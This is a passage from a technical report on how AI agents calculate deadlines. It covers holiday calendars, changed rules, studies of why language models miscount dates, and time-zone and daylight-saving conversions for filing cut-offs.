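The housing benefits program was about 20,000 lines long, including the text of the law. The tool found two problems in it automatically and 16 more after the researchers had extracted some of the durations by hand, although ten could occur only before 2023. The method can raise false alarms but raised none in this study. A more important limit is that it starts from code, so it would not detect that a programmer had counted from the wrong event. It also only shows where more than one result is possible. Someone with legal authority still has to choose, and until then the researchers'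 software stops with an error by default. Software that computes deadlines for an agent should also stop until someone has chosen.

### Holidays are data

Every counting rule needs a list of holidays, and the right list depends on the place and the purpose. Under Appellate Rule 26, legal holidays include the named federal ones and any other day that the President or Congress declares a holiday. For periods that run forward from an event, they also include holidays of the state where the trial court or the appeals court's main clerk's office is located. In the Los Angeles case, both are in California.

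The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims' *Rule 26* does not account for state holidays, but it extends a period that ends on a day when the Chief Judge has closed the court. Financial markets have their own holiday calendars. The New York Stock Exchange closes on Good Friday, which is not a federal holiday, and stays open on Veterans Day, a federal holiday. In 2026 Boxing Day falls on a Saturday, so Monday 28 December is a UK bank holiday and the London payment in the comparison above moves to Tuesday.

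Governments also add holidays at short notice. In September 2022 the UK announced a bank holiday for Queen Elizabeth II's funeral nine days in advance. If the President declared 28 December 2026 a holiday, the last day to appeal would become the 29th. An agent should not rely on such an extension. But when a deadline is counted backwards from an event, a new holiday can make the last day earlier, and an agent using an old holiday list would then be late.

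Juneteenth, on 19 June, became a federal holiday in 2021, so Justia's *Rule 26*, a 2013 copy of the rule, does not list it. In 2026 it fell on a Friday. A backward count that reached that day should have continued to Thursday the 18th, but software using only the 2013 list would have set the deadline a day late. Loading the holiday list from an official source and recording the date it was loaded is safer, because the list for a future year may change.

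### When the rule itself has changed

The time limit for most British employment tribunal claims rose from three months less one day to six months less one day on 1 October 2026. Acas explains that the date of the problem determines which limit applies. An employee underpaid on 30 September had until 29 December 2026 to claim, while one underpaid a day later has until 31 March 2027.

An agent therefore has to apply the version of the rule that covers the event, which is not always the newest one. An agent that read the current law in December 2026 and applied six months to the September underpayment would give a deadline of 29 March 2027, three months too late.

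Scotland has a further exception, under which the six-month limit for breach of contract claims covers only breaches on or after 9 November 2026. A Scottish worker whose employer broke the contract and underpaid wages on 20 October would have until 19 January to claim for the breach and until 19 April to claim for the wages.

Older pages about this change are easy to find and were often accurate when written. An earlier version of Acas' official guidance, *Employment tribunal time limits*, gives three months for most claims and mentions the coming increase further down. An agent that saved only the opening lines would have kept the old limit. Thompsons, a law firm, wrote before the change that contract claims would stay at three months, but Acas now lists only the Scottish ones as an exception.

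A language model can also recall an outdated rule, with no date to show its age. GPT-5.5's training text, for example, ended ten months before the six-month limit took effect. Newer training text may not fully solve this, because the earlier three-month limit applied for decades and probably appears far more often.

In an older American example, Appellate Rule 26 excluded weekends and holidays from periods shorter than 11 days until December 2009. The *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2008) called for deleting that provision, but OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 26* still shows it without warning that it is outdated. If an event on Wednesday 2 December 2026 starts a ten-day period, the period ends on Monday the 14th under the current rule and Wednesday the 16th under the old one. For the 30-day appeal, both versions give 28 December, so testing an agent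 on that case alone would not reveal that it had the old rule.

Official websites can carry outdated rules. The Northern District of Illinois' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a page on the court's website, has the old wording of Civil Rule 6. Rule numbers can also mislead, because different sets of rules reuse them. The Middle District of North Carolina's *Amendments to Federal Rules* (2025) lists changes to "Civil Rules 16 and 26" from 1 December 2025. Civil Rule 26 governs the exchange of evidence before trial and is unrelated to Appellate Rule 26.

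### What to record

The agent should keep a record that lets another person, or a second program, reach the same date without rereading the whole file. For the Los Angeles appeal it could look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Trigger event | Entry of the judgment on 25 November 2026, with the number of the docket entry |
| Period and source | 30 days under Appellate Rule 4(a)(1)(A); the United States is not a party |
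| Counting rule and version | Appellate Rule 26(a), with the date of the edition and the date the agent read it |
| Jurisdiction | Federal trial court in Los Angeles, Ninth Circuit, California state holidays |
| Holiday list | Source and date of retrieval |
| Working | Day 30 is Friday 25 December, a holiday; the last day is Monday 28 December |
| What would change the result | A motion that restarts the period, a new holiday or an amended rule |

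The jurisdiction needs its own line because a correct source can contain rules that don't apply. The Fourth Circuit's edition gives the national text of Rule 26, followed by a local rule that requires lawyers to certify in writing when they rely on a state holiday for extra time. Appeals from Los Angeles go to the Ninth Circuit, where that local rule doesn't apply. The national text is the same in both circuits, so the agent can use the Fourth Circuit's copy to count the days, but it has to look up the Ninth Circuit's local rules before it files.

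## Why language models miscount days

An agent that has found the right event and the right rule still has to count the days. Ordinary date code does this reliably, but a model that answers without calling code generates the date one token at a time, like the rest of its text. Its accuracy depends on how the date is written, how long the count is and, above all, whether the model writes out its working.

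### One count by hand

Suppose a court enters a judgment on Tuesday 8 February 2028, and the 30-day appeal period applies. The day of entry doesn't count, so day 1 is 9 February. Because 2028 is a leap year, February has 29 − 8 = 21 days left after the 8th. The remaining nine days fall in March, so the last day is Thursday 9 March.

An off-by-one error can enter at the start of the count, at the leap day or at the month end:

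| Count | Days in February | Days in March | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21 | 9 | Thu 9 March |
| Counting 8 February as day 1 | 22 | 8 | Wed 8 March, a day early |
| Forgetting 29 February | 20 | 10 | Fri 10 March, a day late |
| Giving 29 February and 1 March the same number | 21 | 10 | Fri 10 March, a day late |
| Counting 8 February and forgetting 29 February | 21 | 9 | Thu 9 March, correct by luck |

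The last row is realistic. When Zhyrko and colleagues tested models on British tribunal cases, one of the smaller models reached a correct deadline through two errors that cancelled out. Weekends can also hide a miscount. In the Los Angeles appeal, a model that put day 30 one day late, on Saturday 26 December, would still arrive at Monday the 28th.

Small models make the first mistake even on simple questions. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes a test that asks which weekday 31 January is if 1 January is a Monday. The 31st is 30 days later, or four weeks and two days, so the answer is Wednesday. Phi-3-mini (2024), Llama 3.2 3B (2024) and Gemma 3 4B (2025) all answered Tuesday, which is the answer you get by counting Monday as the first of the two extra days.

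### How "20250312" reaches the model

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary mostly from character sequences that are common in ordinary text, so the tokens may not match the year, month and day in a date.

A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits "20250312" (12 March 2025) into "202", "503" and "12". The first token lacks the last digit of the year, the second joins that digit to the month, and only the third is a complete part of the date. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and has to recover 2025, 03 and 12 from their order.

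The split also makes simple changes look odd. Moving the date one month later gives "20250412" and changes the middle token to "504". Moving it one year later gives "20260312" and changes the same token to "603". The token that looks most like a year, "202", stays the same in both cases.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, proposed a measure of this damage, the date fragmentation ratio. It compares the tokeniser's output with a reference split into year, month and day:

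F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses separators such as hyphens. Otherwise each is 0. N − N₀ is the number of extra tokens compared with the reference. θ measures how much the tokens differ from the reference tokens, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. In the example, the tokeniser breaks up the year and month but produces no extra tokens. One token in three matches the reference, so θ is 2/3 and F is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

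Some of the ratios in the paper don't match this formula. For a date written as "10271606", the paper gives 0.40 for GPT-4o's three-digit groups, which matches. For tokenisers that separate every digit, the paper gives 0.55, but the formula gives 0.65. The ratio is better for ranking tokenisers than for comparing them exactly.

Bhatia and colleagues then gave models 6,500 questions about dates in various formats. Accuracy tended to be lower where fragmentation was higher, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four historical periods (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). GPT-4o-mini (2024) was right 71.2% of the time on dates such as 12/03/2025 and 61.2% on dates written in the same order without slashes, such as 12032025. It scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025 but 58.2% on later ones.

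These figures don't prove that the split causes the errors, since unusual dates are also rare in training text and a model may do badly on them for that reason alone. The grading was also more lenient than a court would be. For the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, both 18 November and 17 December 1997 counted as correct, because the starting date could be 5 April or 4 May.

### Putting the pieces back together

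Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao tested four Qwen2.5 models (2024) with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to find out where a model reassembles a date. A model processes its tokens in a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. The researchers showed the models pairs of dates in different formats, and in half of the pairs both dates were the same. At each layer they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the two dates matched. They recorded the first layer at which the probe was right 80% of the time.

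For dates from 1600 to 2010, the probe reached 80% at layer 12 in the smallest model, layer 15 in the 1.5-billion model, layer 8 in the 3-billion model and layer 4 in the largest. The layers were the same for dates after 2025. *Date Fragments* concludes that larger models repair broken dates sooner, but its results for 2010 to 2025 don't fit this conclusion. For those dates, the probe reached 80% at layer 17 in the largest model and layer 16 in the 1.5-billion model, and never reached it in the smallest.

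The probes show that a model can recover a date from its fragments, but recognising that two strings mean the same day is much easier than counting days from that date. Every model with published scores recognised matching dates at least 88% of the time, yet the best of them, OLMo-2-7B (2024), got only 64.7% of the date arithmetic right.

### When the split matters

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) later tested the explanation across languages in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 750 English questions from three existing datasets and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. In each language, they wrote every question with four date formats, some using the Islamic or the Chinese lunar calendar, which made 15,000 examples. The benchmark, MultiTempBench, covers date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. In March 2026 they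 ran it on 20 models, which had to answer without writing out any steps.

In Hausa and Arabic, fragmentation predicted errors in date arithmetic very well, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.89. Tokenisers split even Hausa month names. Gemma 3's tokeniser breaks "Oktoba" into three pieces but keeps the English "October" whole. In English the correlation was only −0.17. A likely reason is that training text contains so many English dates that models learn to put the usual fragments back together.

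For English and Chinese, a better predictor was how the model represents time. The researchers took the internal numbers a model produces for the years 1990 to 2024 and tested whether a simple linear formula could read the year from them. This works well if the model places the years in order along a roughly straight line. The correlation between how well the formula worked and how many questions the model answered correctly was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German and only 0.10 in Hausa.

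Both results are correlations, and two languages are too few to represent all those with little training text. The amount of text also doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o (2024) averaged 71.3% in Arabic but 54.3% in English. Still, the evidence suggests that tokenisation isn't the main problem for an English-language appeal. Writing "12 March 2025" instead of "20250312" is an easy precaution, but it won't make a model count correctly.

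### Longer counts

Early benchmarks couldn't show which part of a calculation went wrong. DateLogicQA (2025) tested how models handle different date formats. Test of Time (2024), which has more than 46,000 questions, put its date arithmetic into short stories, such as one about a tower that took four years to build. In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) argue that a wrong answer to such a question may come from misreading the story, the date or the required output format rather than from the arithmetic. In their own test, since extended to newer models, models receive a date in a standard format and must give the date 250 days later.

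Across nine wordings of the request, each tested on 100 dates, GPT-5 (2025) scored between 88% and 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) between 67% and 85%, and GPT-4o-mini between 22% and 30%. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) ranged from 24% to 100%. Its worst score came with a prompt that included worked examples, which developers often add to make a model more reliable. The dates ran from the year 1000 to 9999, so these scores may understate how well the models count from dates near the present.

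Gaere and von Wangenheim tested a wider range of counts on only one model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters (2024), which they trained specifically to add days. After a million training examples, it scored 99.9% on counts of 1 to 100 days, 93.5% on 1 to 1,000 days and 19% on 1 to 2,500 days. Accuracy fell because the model had to handle many different counts, not because the counts were larger. The same model scored 100% on counts of 1,001 to 1,100 days.

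The model handled dates it had never seen, so the researchers are partly right that it learned addition itself and did not merely memorise answers. But it needed far more training for each wider range, which a program with a general rule for adding days would not. Specialised training may also fail to carry over to other questions, as *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) found with CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark that covers clock changes.

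*Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs* (Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues, 2026) uses counts closer to those in everyday deadlines. The Amazon team generated 104,000 questions in ten languages and told eight models, including several from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families (2024), to answer without explanation. The shortest date counts were 1 to 4 days and the longest were 32 to 64. Accuracy on tasks that require calculation fell steadily as the numbers grew, though larger models generally lost less.

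Repeated counts were much harder than single ones. With intervals of 4 to 8 days, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered every English question about adding days, but it scored 66% when asked for a later date in a series, such as the second occurrence of something that repeats every seven days. Claude 3 Haiku's score dropped from 99% to 9%. An agent faces this kind of question when it has to work out the date of a subscription's third renewal.

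The models seemed to answer weekday questions from memory. Accuracy held up for dates in the near future, but most models did much worse on dates after about 2050, which training text rarely mentions. An irrelevant sentence in the prompt, such as one about a brother's new motorcycle, lowered some models' weekday scores by 10 to 22 percentage points. An agent reading a long email thread faces many such sentences. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that current benchmarks largely reward models for remembering how time usually works.

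### Other calendars

Language models have less to recall when they work with dates outside the Gregorian calendar. Official documents in Japan, for example, often number years from the start of an emperor's era, so 2026 is Reiwa 8. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 (2024) converted years into this system almost perfectly but had trouble adding ten years across the end of an era.

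Ten years after September of Heisei 27 is September of Reiwa 7, because the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. Several models gave impossible years such as Heisei 37, which is what adding 10 to 27 gives. For the one model with public training data, LLM-jp-3-13B (2024), accuracy closely followed how often the years of the later era appeared in that data. The correlation was 0.996 but rests on only four era changes.

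Full dates are harder than years. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) asked models to move a date by a few days, weeks or years and convert the result between the Gregorian calendar and one of five others: Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), averaged 34.5% on 37,380 questions with starting dates from 1960 to 2060. All of them did worse on future dates. They also did worse converting into the Gregorian calendar than from it, and an agent has to convert into it when a notice gives a deadline in another calendar.

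Even 34.5% may be too high. Some questions asked for a date and others for a yes or no, and the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was yes. Miao and colleagues put the expected score from guessing on those questions at 50%, but a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. *Not All Time Is Gregorian*, a benchmark that includes the Nepali and Indian calendar Vikram Samvat, also found models unreliable outside the Gregorian calendar.

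### What writing out the steps changes

Most of the low scores above come from models that have since been replaced, and many come from tests that did not allow the model to write out its reasoning. A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. If it reasons step by step, it can write down that 21 days remain in February and use that number in the next step.

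In October 2026, *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) compared answering in a single pass with reasoning before answering. It tested three recent open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on three sets of questions covering date arithmetic, comparisons of amounts, and legal deadlines. Some questions closely resemble a real filing, where the model must leave out the day of service, add three days for post, and then move the deadline past a weekend and Christmas. In a single pass, the models scored 56% to 66%, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest. With reasoning, all three scored 98% to 100%. On 161 such questions, reasoning corrected 62 of Gemma's answers and made none of its correct answers wrong.

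The questions may have been easier than those an agent meets. GPT-5.5 wrote them, and the researchers kept only those on which GPT-6 Astra independently gave the same answer. This filter would tend to remove the most confusing cases. Each question also stated the facts and the rule, so the model didn't have to find either.

Prompts that ask for step-by-step work have had less consistent effects on other models. The scores below come from Gaere and von Wangenheim, who also asked whether 250 days were enough to prepare for an event, a question on which guessing would score 50%. The ranges show how much the result depended on wording.

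| Task | Model | Steps not requested | Steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 250 days enough? | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 54–68% | 100% |
| Are 250 days enough? | GPT-5 (2025) | 60–71% | 75–86% |
| Add 250 days | GPT-5 (2025) | 88–97% | 94–95% |
| Add 250 days | Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 24–100% | 39–80% |

Reasoning also helps less when the model lacks the facts it needs. On SPAN's calendar conversions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (2024) scored well above the six ordinary models but still got only 59.3% right.

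The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, appear to have no published date-counting scores. They probably count ordinary dates very accurately when they reason, judging by the results for smaller open models. This inference doesn't cover cases where an agent skips the reasoning to save time or money.

### Wrong dates that look right

Typical error size differs between studies. When models failed to add 250 days correctly in PRIMETIME, they usually missed by more than 100 days, which a basic plausibility check would catch. The single-pass errors that Chen and colleagues examined were typically off by one day, and errors that small are the most likely to go unnoticed. The models in that study chose from a fixed set of answers, so the wrong answers available to them may partly explain why the errors were small.

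Some benchmarks deliberately accept day counts that are off by one. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reproduces grading instructions that allow this for LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory. The tolerance is reasonable for a question about how long ago a user went on holiday, but a high score on such a test doesn't show whether an agent would file on the deadline or a day late.

The model's confidence doesn't help much in spotting errors either. Across all 9,620 questions in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, many of them unrelated to dates, Gemma-4-31B assigned at least 99% probability to its single-pass answer 99.4% of the time, yet about one answer in five was wrong. The gap between the raw scores of the top two answers was more useful, and the researchers used it to choose which questions to send back for step-by-step reasoning. A user who sees only "the last day is 10 March" can't see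 that gap.

Newer reasoning models miscount ordinary dates much less often, but they are still less reliable with unusual formats, other calendars and distant years. Because a wrong date looks the same as a correct one, an agent should not rely on a date that only a model has counted when it files something.

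## Converting the cut-off across time zones and clock changes

The last day for the Los Angeles appeal is Monday 28 December 2026, and an electronic filing counts until midnight at the end of that day in the court's time zone. The agent's server runs on UTC and the user lives in New York, so neither clock will read midnight at the cut-off. To convert a local time to UTC, the agent subtracts the place's UTC offset on that date. Los Angeles is at −08:00 in winter, so the agent adds eight hours and gets 08:00 UTC on Tuesday 29 December. New York is at −05:00, so the cut-off there is 03:00 on Tuesday.

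| Place | UTC offset | Local time at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | −10:00 | Mon 28 December, 22:00 |
| Los Angeles | −08:00 | Tue 29 December, 00:00 |
| Vancouver | −07:00 | Tue 29 December, 01:00 |
| New York | −05:00 | Tue 29 December, 03:00 |
| London | +00:00 | Tue 29 December, 08:00 |
| Kathmandu | +05:45 | Tue 29 December, 13:45 |
| Kiritimati | +14:00 | Tue 29 December, 22:00 |

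"Midnight on 28 December" can also mean the start of that day, 24 hours before the intended cut-off. Writing the cut-off as 00:00 on 29 December, with the offset −08:00, removes the ambiguity.

In July, Los Angeles is at −07:00, so a midnight cut-off there falls at 07:00 UTC. An agent that used the winter offset of −08:00 would place it at 08:00 UTC and might file an hour late.

### Local times that do not exist or occur twice

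New York's clocks will skip from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. on 14 March 2027, so a payment service there that closes at 2:30 every night will have no 2:30 that night. If its software uses the offset from before the change, −05:00, it will convert 2:30 to 07:30 UTC, when clocks will show 3:30. If it uses the new offset, −04:00, it will get 06:30 UTC, when clocks will show 1:30. It could also reject the time as invalid. Unless the operator has published its choice, the agent should assume that the service closes at 1:30.

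When clocks go back in autumn, an hour repeats. On 1 November 2026, clocks in New York reached 1:30 a.m. at 05:30 UTC, went back from 2:00 to 1:00, and reached 1:30 again at 06:30 UTC. An agent with a 1:30 deadline should act before the earlier of the two. If it must not act too early, for example because a service has to keep running until 1:30, it should wait for the later one. The repeated hour also makes receipts hard to put in order, because one stamped 1:10 may be newer than one stamped 1:50. Including the UTC offset in each stamp shows which came first.

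American clocks change at 2 a.m., so a midnight cut-off in a US court never falls in the missing or repeated hour, but overnight payment runs and maintenance windows can.

### When 24 hours is not one day

A clock change makes one day in spring 23 hours long and one in autumn 25. In New York, 24 hours after noon on Saturday 13 March 2027 is 1 p.m. on Sunday, while one day later is noon. An agent that has one day to act but adds 24 hours could therefore be up to an hour late. In autumn, an agent can be late if it has 24 hours but treats them as one day. Twenty-four hours after noon on 31 October 2026 was 11 a.m. on 1 November, so an agent with 24 hours to cancel a booking would have been late if it had waited until just before noon.

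Places also change their clocks on different dates. London is normally five hours ahead of New York, so a 17:00 cut-off in New York is 22:00 in London. By Monday 15 March 2027, New York's clocks will have gone forward, but London's won't change until Sunday 28 March. The cut-off on 15 March is therefore 21:00 in London, and an agent that added the usual five hours could miss it by an hour.

These March dates follow from current law, which Congress may change. The House of Representatives voted 308 to 117 for permanent daylight saving time on 14 July 2026 (ABC News, *House passes bipartisan bill to make daylight saving time permanent*, 2026). *Time for change?* (News From The States, 2026) predicted a renewed push once senators returned on 9 November. *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (Associated Press via PBS News, 29 October 2026)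 described a Senate vote before the end of the year as unlikely.

If a new law moved clocks forward before March, 24 hours after noon on the 13th would be noon on the 14th. The London example would not change, because New York would be at −04:00 on 15 March with or without the law.

### Offsets with minutes, and the date line

Kathmandu is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, so a 17:00 cut-off there is 11:15 UTC. An agent that dropped the minutes would get 12:00 UTC and could file 45 minutes late. Rounding up to six hours would give 11:00 UTC, which is 15 minutes early and wouldn't cause a missed deadline. Clock changes can also be less than an hour, as on Australia's Lord Howe Island, where clocks move by 30 minutes.

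Near the international date line, an agent can get the time right but the date wrong. Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, is exactly 24 hours ahead of Honolulu, so clocks in the two places show the same time on different dates. A cut-off at the end of 28 December on Kiritimati falls at 10:00 UTC on the 28th, when that day is just starting in Honolulu. A user in Honolulu who filed at nine in the morning on 28 December would be nine hours late.

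### Knowing the offset and not using it

The arithmetic in these examples is short, but it also requires facts about places. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested whether models could combine the two. They wrote about 333,000 questions covering 289 places in 217 countries and put them to eight open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families (2023 and 2024). Every question gave the date and time in one place. The model had to repeat that time, add hours to it, convert it to another place, or both add and convert. They asked each question in three ways and counted it as correct if at least two answers were right.

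Llama 3 70B, the best model, was right almost every time when it only had to repeat the time or add hours. It scored 56.1% on converting the time to another place and 33.4% on doing both together. (The paper's introduction gives 25.4% for the hardest task.) But when the researchers asked the model for each place's time zone, it answered correctly for 90% of the places.

One of the researchers then went through a sample of 200 wrong answers that the model had given on the hardest task:

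| Error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong UTC offset for at least one place | 48.2% |
| Mishandled daylight saving time when converting the current time | 25.3% |
| Had both offsets right but miscalculated the difference | 22.3% |

The remaining 4.2% of errors fit none of these categories. If there had been exactly 200 errors, every share would be a multiple of 0.5%, so the true number was probably somewhat smaller. Only one person sorted the errors, so the shares are best treated as approximate. Even so, most errors came from the offset rather than the subtraction.

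Adding the time zones to the hardest questions raised the model's score from 33.4% to 76.3%. The gain was largest for places whose time zones the models had already identified correctly when asked, so they seem to have failed to recall the offset when the calculation needed it. A host system can help by giving the model both offsets, but almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong when the time zones were supplied.

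Holtermann and colleagues found that the model scored highest for Africa, South America and the area around Russia, and lowest for places such as North America and Oceania, although they had expected it to do better on Western countries. A possible reason is that most countries in the first group keep the same offset all year, so the model doesn't have to account for clock changes. The model was also more accurate with familiar place names. Across the two tasks that involved a second place, accuracy fell from 53.9% for pairs of names that the model found fairly predictable to 29.9% for the least predictable pairs. An agent may therefore convert a cut-off correctly for London but incorrectly for a small town in the same time zone.

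All eight models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones probably do much better. Holtermann and colleagues also chose dates at random from 2023, so few of their questions would have fallen on the night of a clock change.

### CivilTime-Bench

*When 1+1 ≠ 2*, published in November 2026, tests those nights directly. Its benchmark, CivilTime-Bench, has 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions that a program generated from templates. It also has 500 more realistic questions about matters such as billing cut-offs and compliance deadlines. GPT-5 Pro wrote these, and three people answered them independently and settled their disagreements. They cover 11 types of task:

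| Task | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding time | 60 | Add minutes or hours to a local time |
| Business days | 60 | Count working days, skipping weekends |
| Skipped times | 50 | Handle a time that the clocks jump over |
| Repeated times | 50 | Use the stated occurrence of a time that happens twice |
| Ambiguous times | 50 | Give both possible instants, or decline, as instructed |
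| Date line | 50 | Convert between places on either side of it |
| Relative days | 50 | Work out phrases such as "the Monday after next" |
| Intervals | 40 | Give the start and end of a period |
| Date constraints | 40 | Find, for example, the first weekday after the 15th |
| Standard week numbers | 25 | Apply the ISO calendar, which puts 1 January 2021 in week 53 of 2020 |
| Start of the week | 25 | Find the first day of a week under a given convention |

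The model must answer in one line, using one of five forms: a date or week, a timestamp with its UTC offset, a pair of timestamps for a time that occurs twice, an interval, or the word ABSTAIN if no valid instant exists. A scoring program extracts the answer, standardizes its format and compares it with the key. An answer that is a minute off scores zero, which is appropriate for deadlines.

On the 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. A fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero because it mostly repeated the question, as models without instruction training often do.

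Explaining the answer format improved the formatting of answers but not always their accuracy. On the generated questions, the share of Microsoft's Phi-4 answers that were in a valid format rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, while the share that were correct fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A well-formatted timestamp is therefore no sign that the conversion is correct.

Worked examples helped the open models more. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the realistic questions rose from 10.2% to 51.8% with eight examples of the same task type. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 76.6% with two examples to 67.8% with eight, but the run with eight had only 412 answers for the 500 questions, and the researchers counted the missing ones as wrong. Among the questions with an answer, it was right about 80% of the time with two examples and 82% with eight.

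The researchers also trained the open models on the 60,011 generated questions. Four of them then scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions from the same generator. Three had valid results on the realistic questions too, where they reached only 36.6% to 45.2%:

| Model | Generated questions, after training | Realistic questions, after training | Realistic questions, untrained but with the format explained |
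|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 39.6% | 28.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74.6% | 36.6% | 45.0% |

For Phi-4, training on 60,000 examples worked less well than a short explanation of the format. A mismatch in the answer keys may explain a little of the drop in scores from generated to realistic questions, since the answer to a week-number question is a week in the generated set and a date in the realistic one. But the mismatch affects at most 25 of the 500 questions, or 5 percentage points, and the drops were 36 to 47 points, so the models had mostly learned the templates.

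*When 1+1 ≠ 2* lists five common kinds of error but doesn't count them:

- rounding or misapplying offsets such as +05:45
- choosing the wrong occurrence of a repeated time
- converting in the wrong direction across the date line
- miscounting business days
- assigning a date near New Year to the wrong ISO week

When the format was explained, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered at most 1.9% of the generated date-line questions and at most 3.0% of the generated business-day questions. GPT-5-nano had particular trouble with skipped times in the realistic set.

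The scores for ambiguous times are less reliable because 964 of the 1,134 generated questions of this type have a faulty key that repeats one time instead of giving two different ones. The scoring program reduces the repeated pair to a single time, so a model that misses the ambiguity can get the point, while one that correctly gives both times loses it. The training questions came from the same generator, so the models probably learned the same mistake.

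The benchmark leaves out public holidays that vary by region or market, so its business-day questions are simpler than calculating a real court deadline. It also tested only small models, once each, and limited their answers to 128 tokens in the prompting tests, which left little room to write out the steps. Its scores show that tests built from templates can greatly overstate a model's reliability, but they don't measure how a leading model of late 2026 would do with time to reason.

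### Clock rules that changed in 2026

A model that reasons perfectly can still use an offset that is out of date. Vancouver and Los Angeles kept the same time for decades, and any model trained before 2026 would have learned that they do. But British Columbia's clocks went forward on 8 March 2026 and will not go back, according to *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Vancouver now stays at UTC−07:00 all year, so on 28 December it is an hour ahead of Los Angeles.

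If the court in the running example were in Vancouver and the user in Los Angeles, midnight at the court would be 11 p.m. for the user. An agent running on GPT-5.5, whose training text predates the change, could file up to an hour late if it relied on that text.

Vancouver's change was one of several. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026c* (2026) records Alberta's move to −06:00 all year and Morocco's move to UTC from 20 September. It says Canada's Northwest Territories will probably follow Alberta.

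A program looks up an offset by supplying a date and the database's name for the time zone, such as America/Los_Angeles. The answer is only as current as the program's copy of the database. The Ubuntu news site OMG! Ubuntu (2026) explained in August that a computer without the latest update would keep applying the old rules for Alberta and Morocco. Updating the operating system may not be enough, because some programming libraries carry their own copy of the database.

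New rules can also break the software that reads them. When announcing the British Columbia release, IANA (2026) warned that the latest version of CLDR, a widely used collection of regional settings, could not handle the change. The maintainers released the data early to give other developers time to test and adapt. As a temporary workaround, the database dates the change to 1 November 2026, when Vancouver's clocks would otherwise have gone back. The workaround doesn't affect the offsets, because Vancouver was already at −07:00 all summer.

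The abbreviations have become less helpful, though. The database now labels Vancouver's time MST (Mountain Standard Time), although many people will still call it Pacific time. Alberta's new label is CST (Central Standard Time). An agent that finds "5 p.m. PST" in a notice from Vancouver should ask which offset the sender means or work to the earlier possible time, 5 p.m. at −07:00.

### Storing a future cut-off

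A UTC instant is enough to record something that has already happened, such as the arrival of a filing. It is not enough for a future local time, because the UTC offset may change before then. Suppose an agent recorded in January 2026 that a bid was due in Vancouver at 17:00 on 15 December. Under the rules it knew, that was 01:00 UTC on the 16th. Vancouver's offset for that date has since changed, so if the agent stored only the UTC instant, it would now be working to 18:00 Vancouver time, an hour after the bid was due.

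In Morocco, the same shortcut would make the agent an hour early. A cut-off of 17:00 in Casablanca on 15 October 2026 was 16:00 UTC under the old rule and 17:00 UTC under the new one. Being early is harmless for a deadline, but not for a cancellation that must not take effect too soon.

The agent should therefore store the local time and the place, and keep the UTC instant next to them:

| Item | Record for the Los Angeles appeal |
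|---|---|
| Local cut-off | 00:00 on 29 December 2026, the end of Monday the 28th |
| Time zone name | America/Los_Angeles |
| Expected offset | −08:00 |
| UTC instant | 08:00 on 29 December 2026 |
| Database version | The release used for the conversion |
| Which time governs | The court's local time |

The local time and the zone name let the host system recalculate the instant after each database update and shortly before filing. If the new result differs from the stored instant, a clock rule has changed or somebody made a mistake, and the agent should work to the earlier time until it knows which. When clocks go back and a local time happens twice, the stored offset identifies which occurrence is meant.

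The last line of the record matters because some cut-offs don't follow local clocks. If a contract sets a deadline at 17:00 UTC and Vancouver changes its time zone rules, the deadline stays the same but falls at a different time on the user's clock. Recalculating the deadline from the old local time would make it wrong.

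## Letting the model read and code compute

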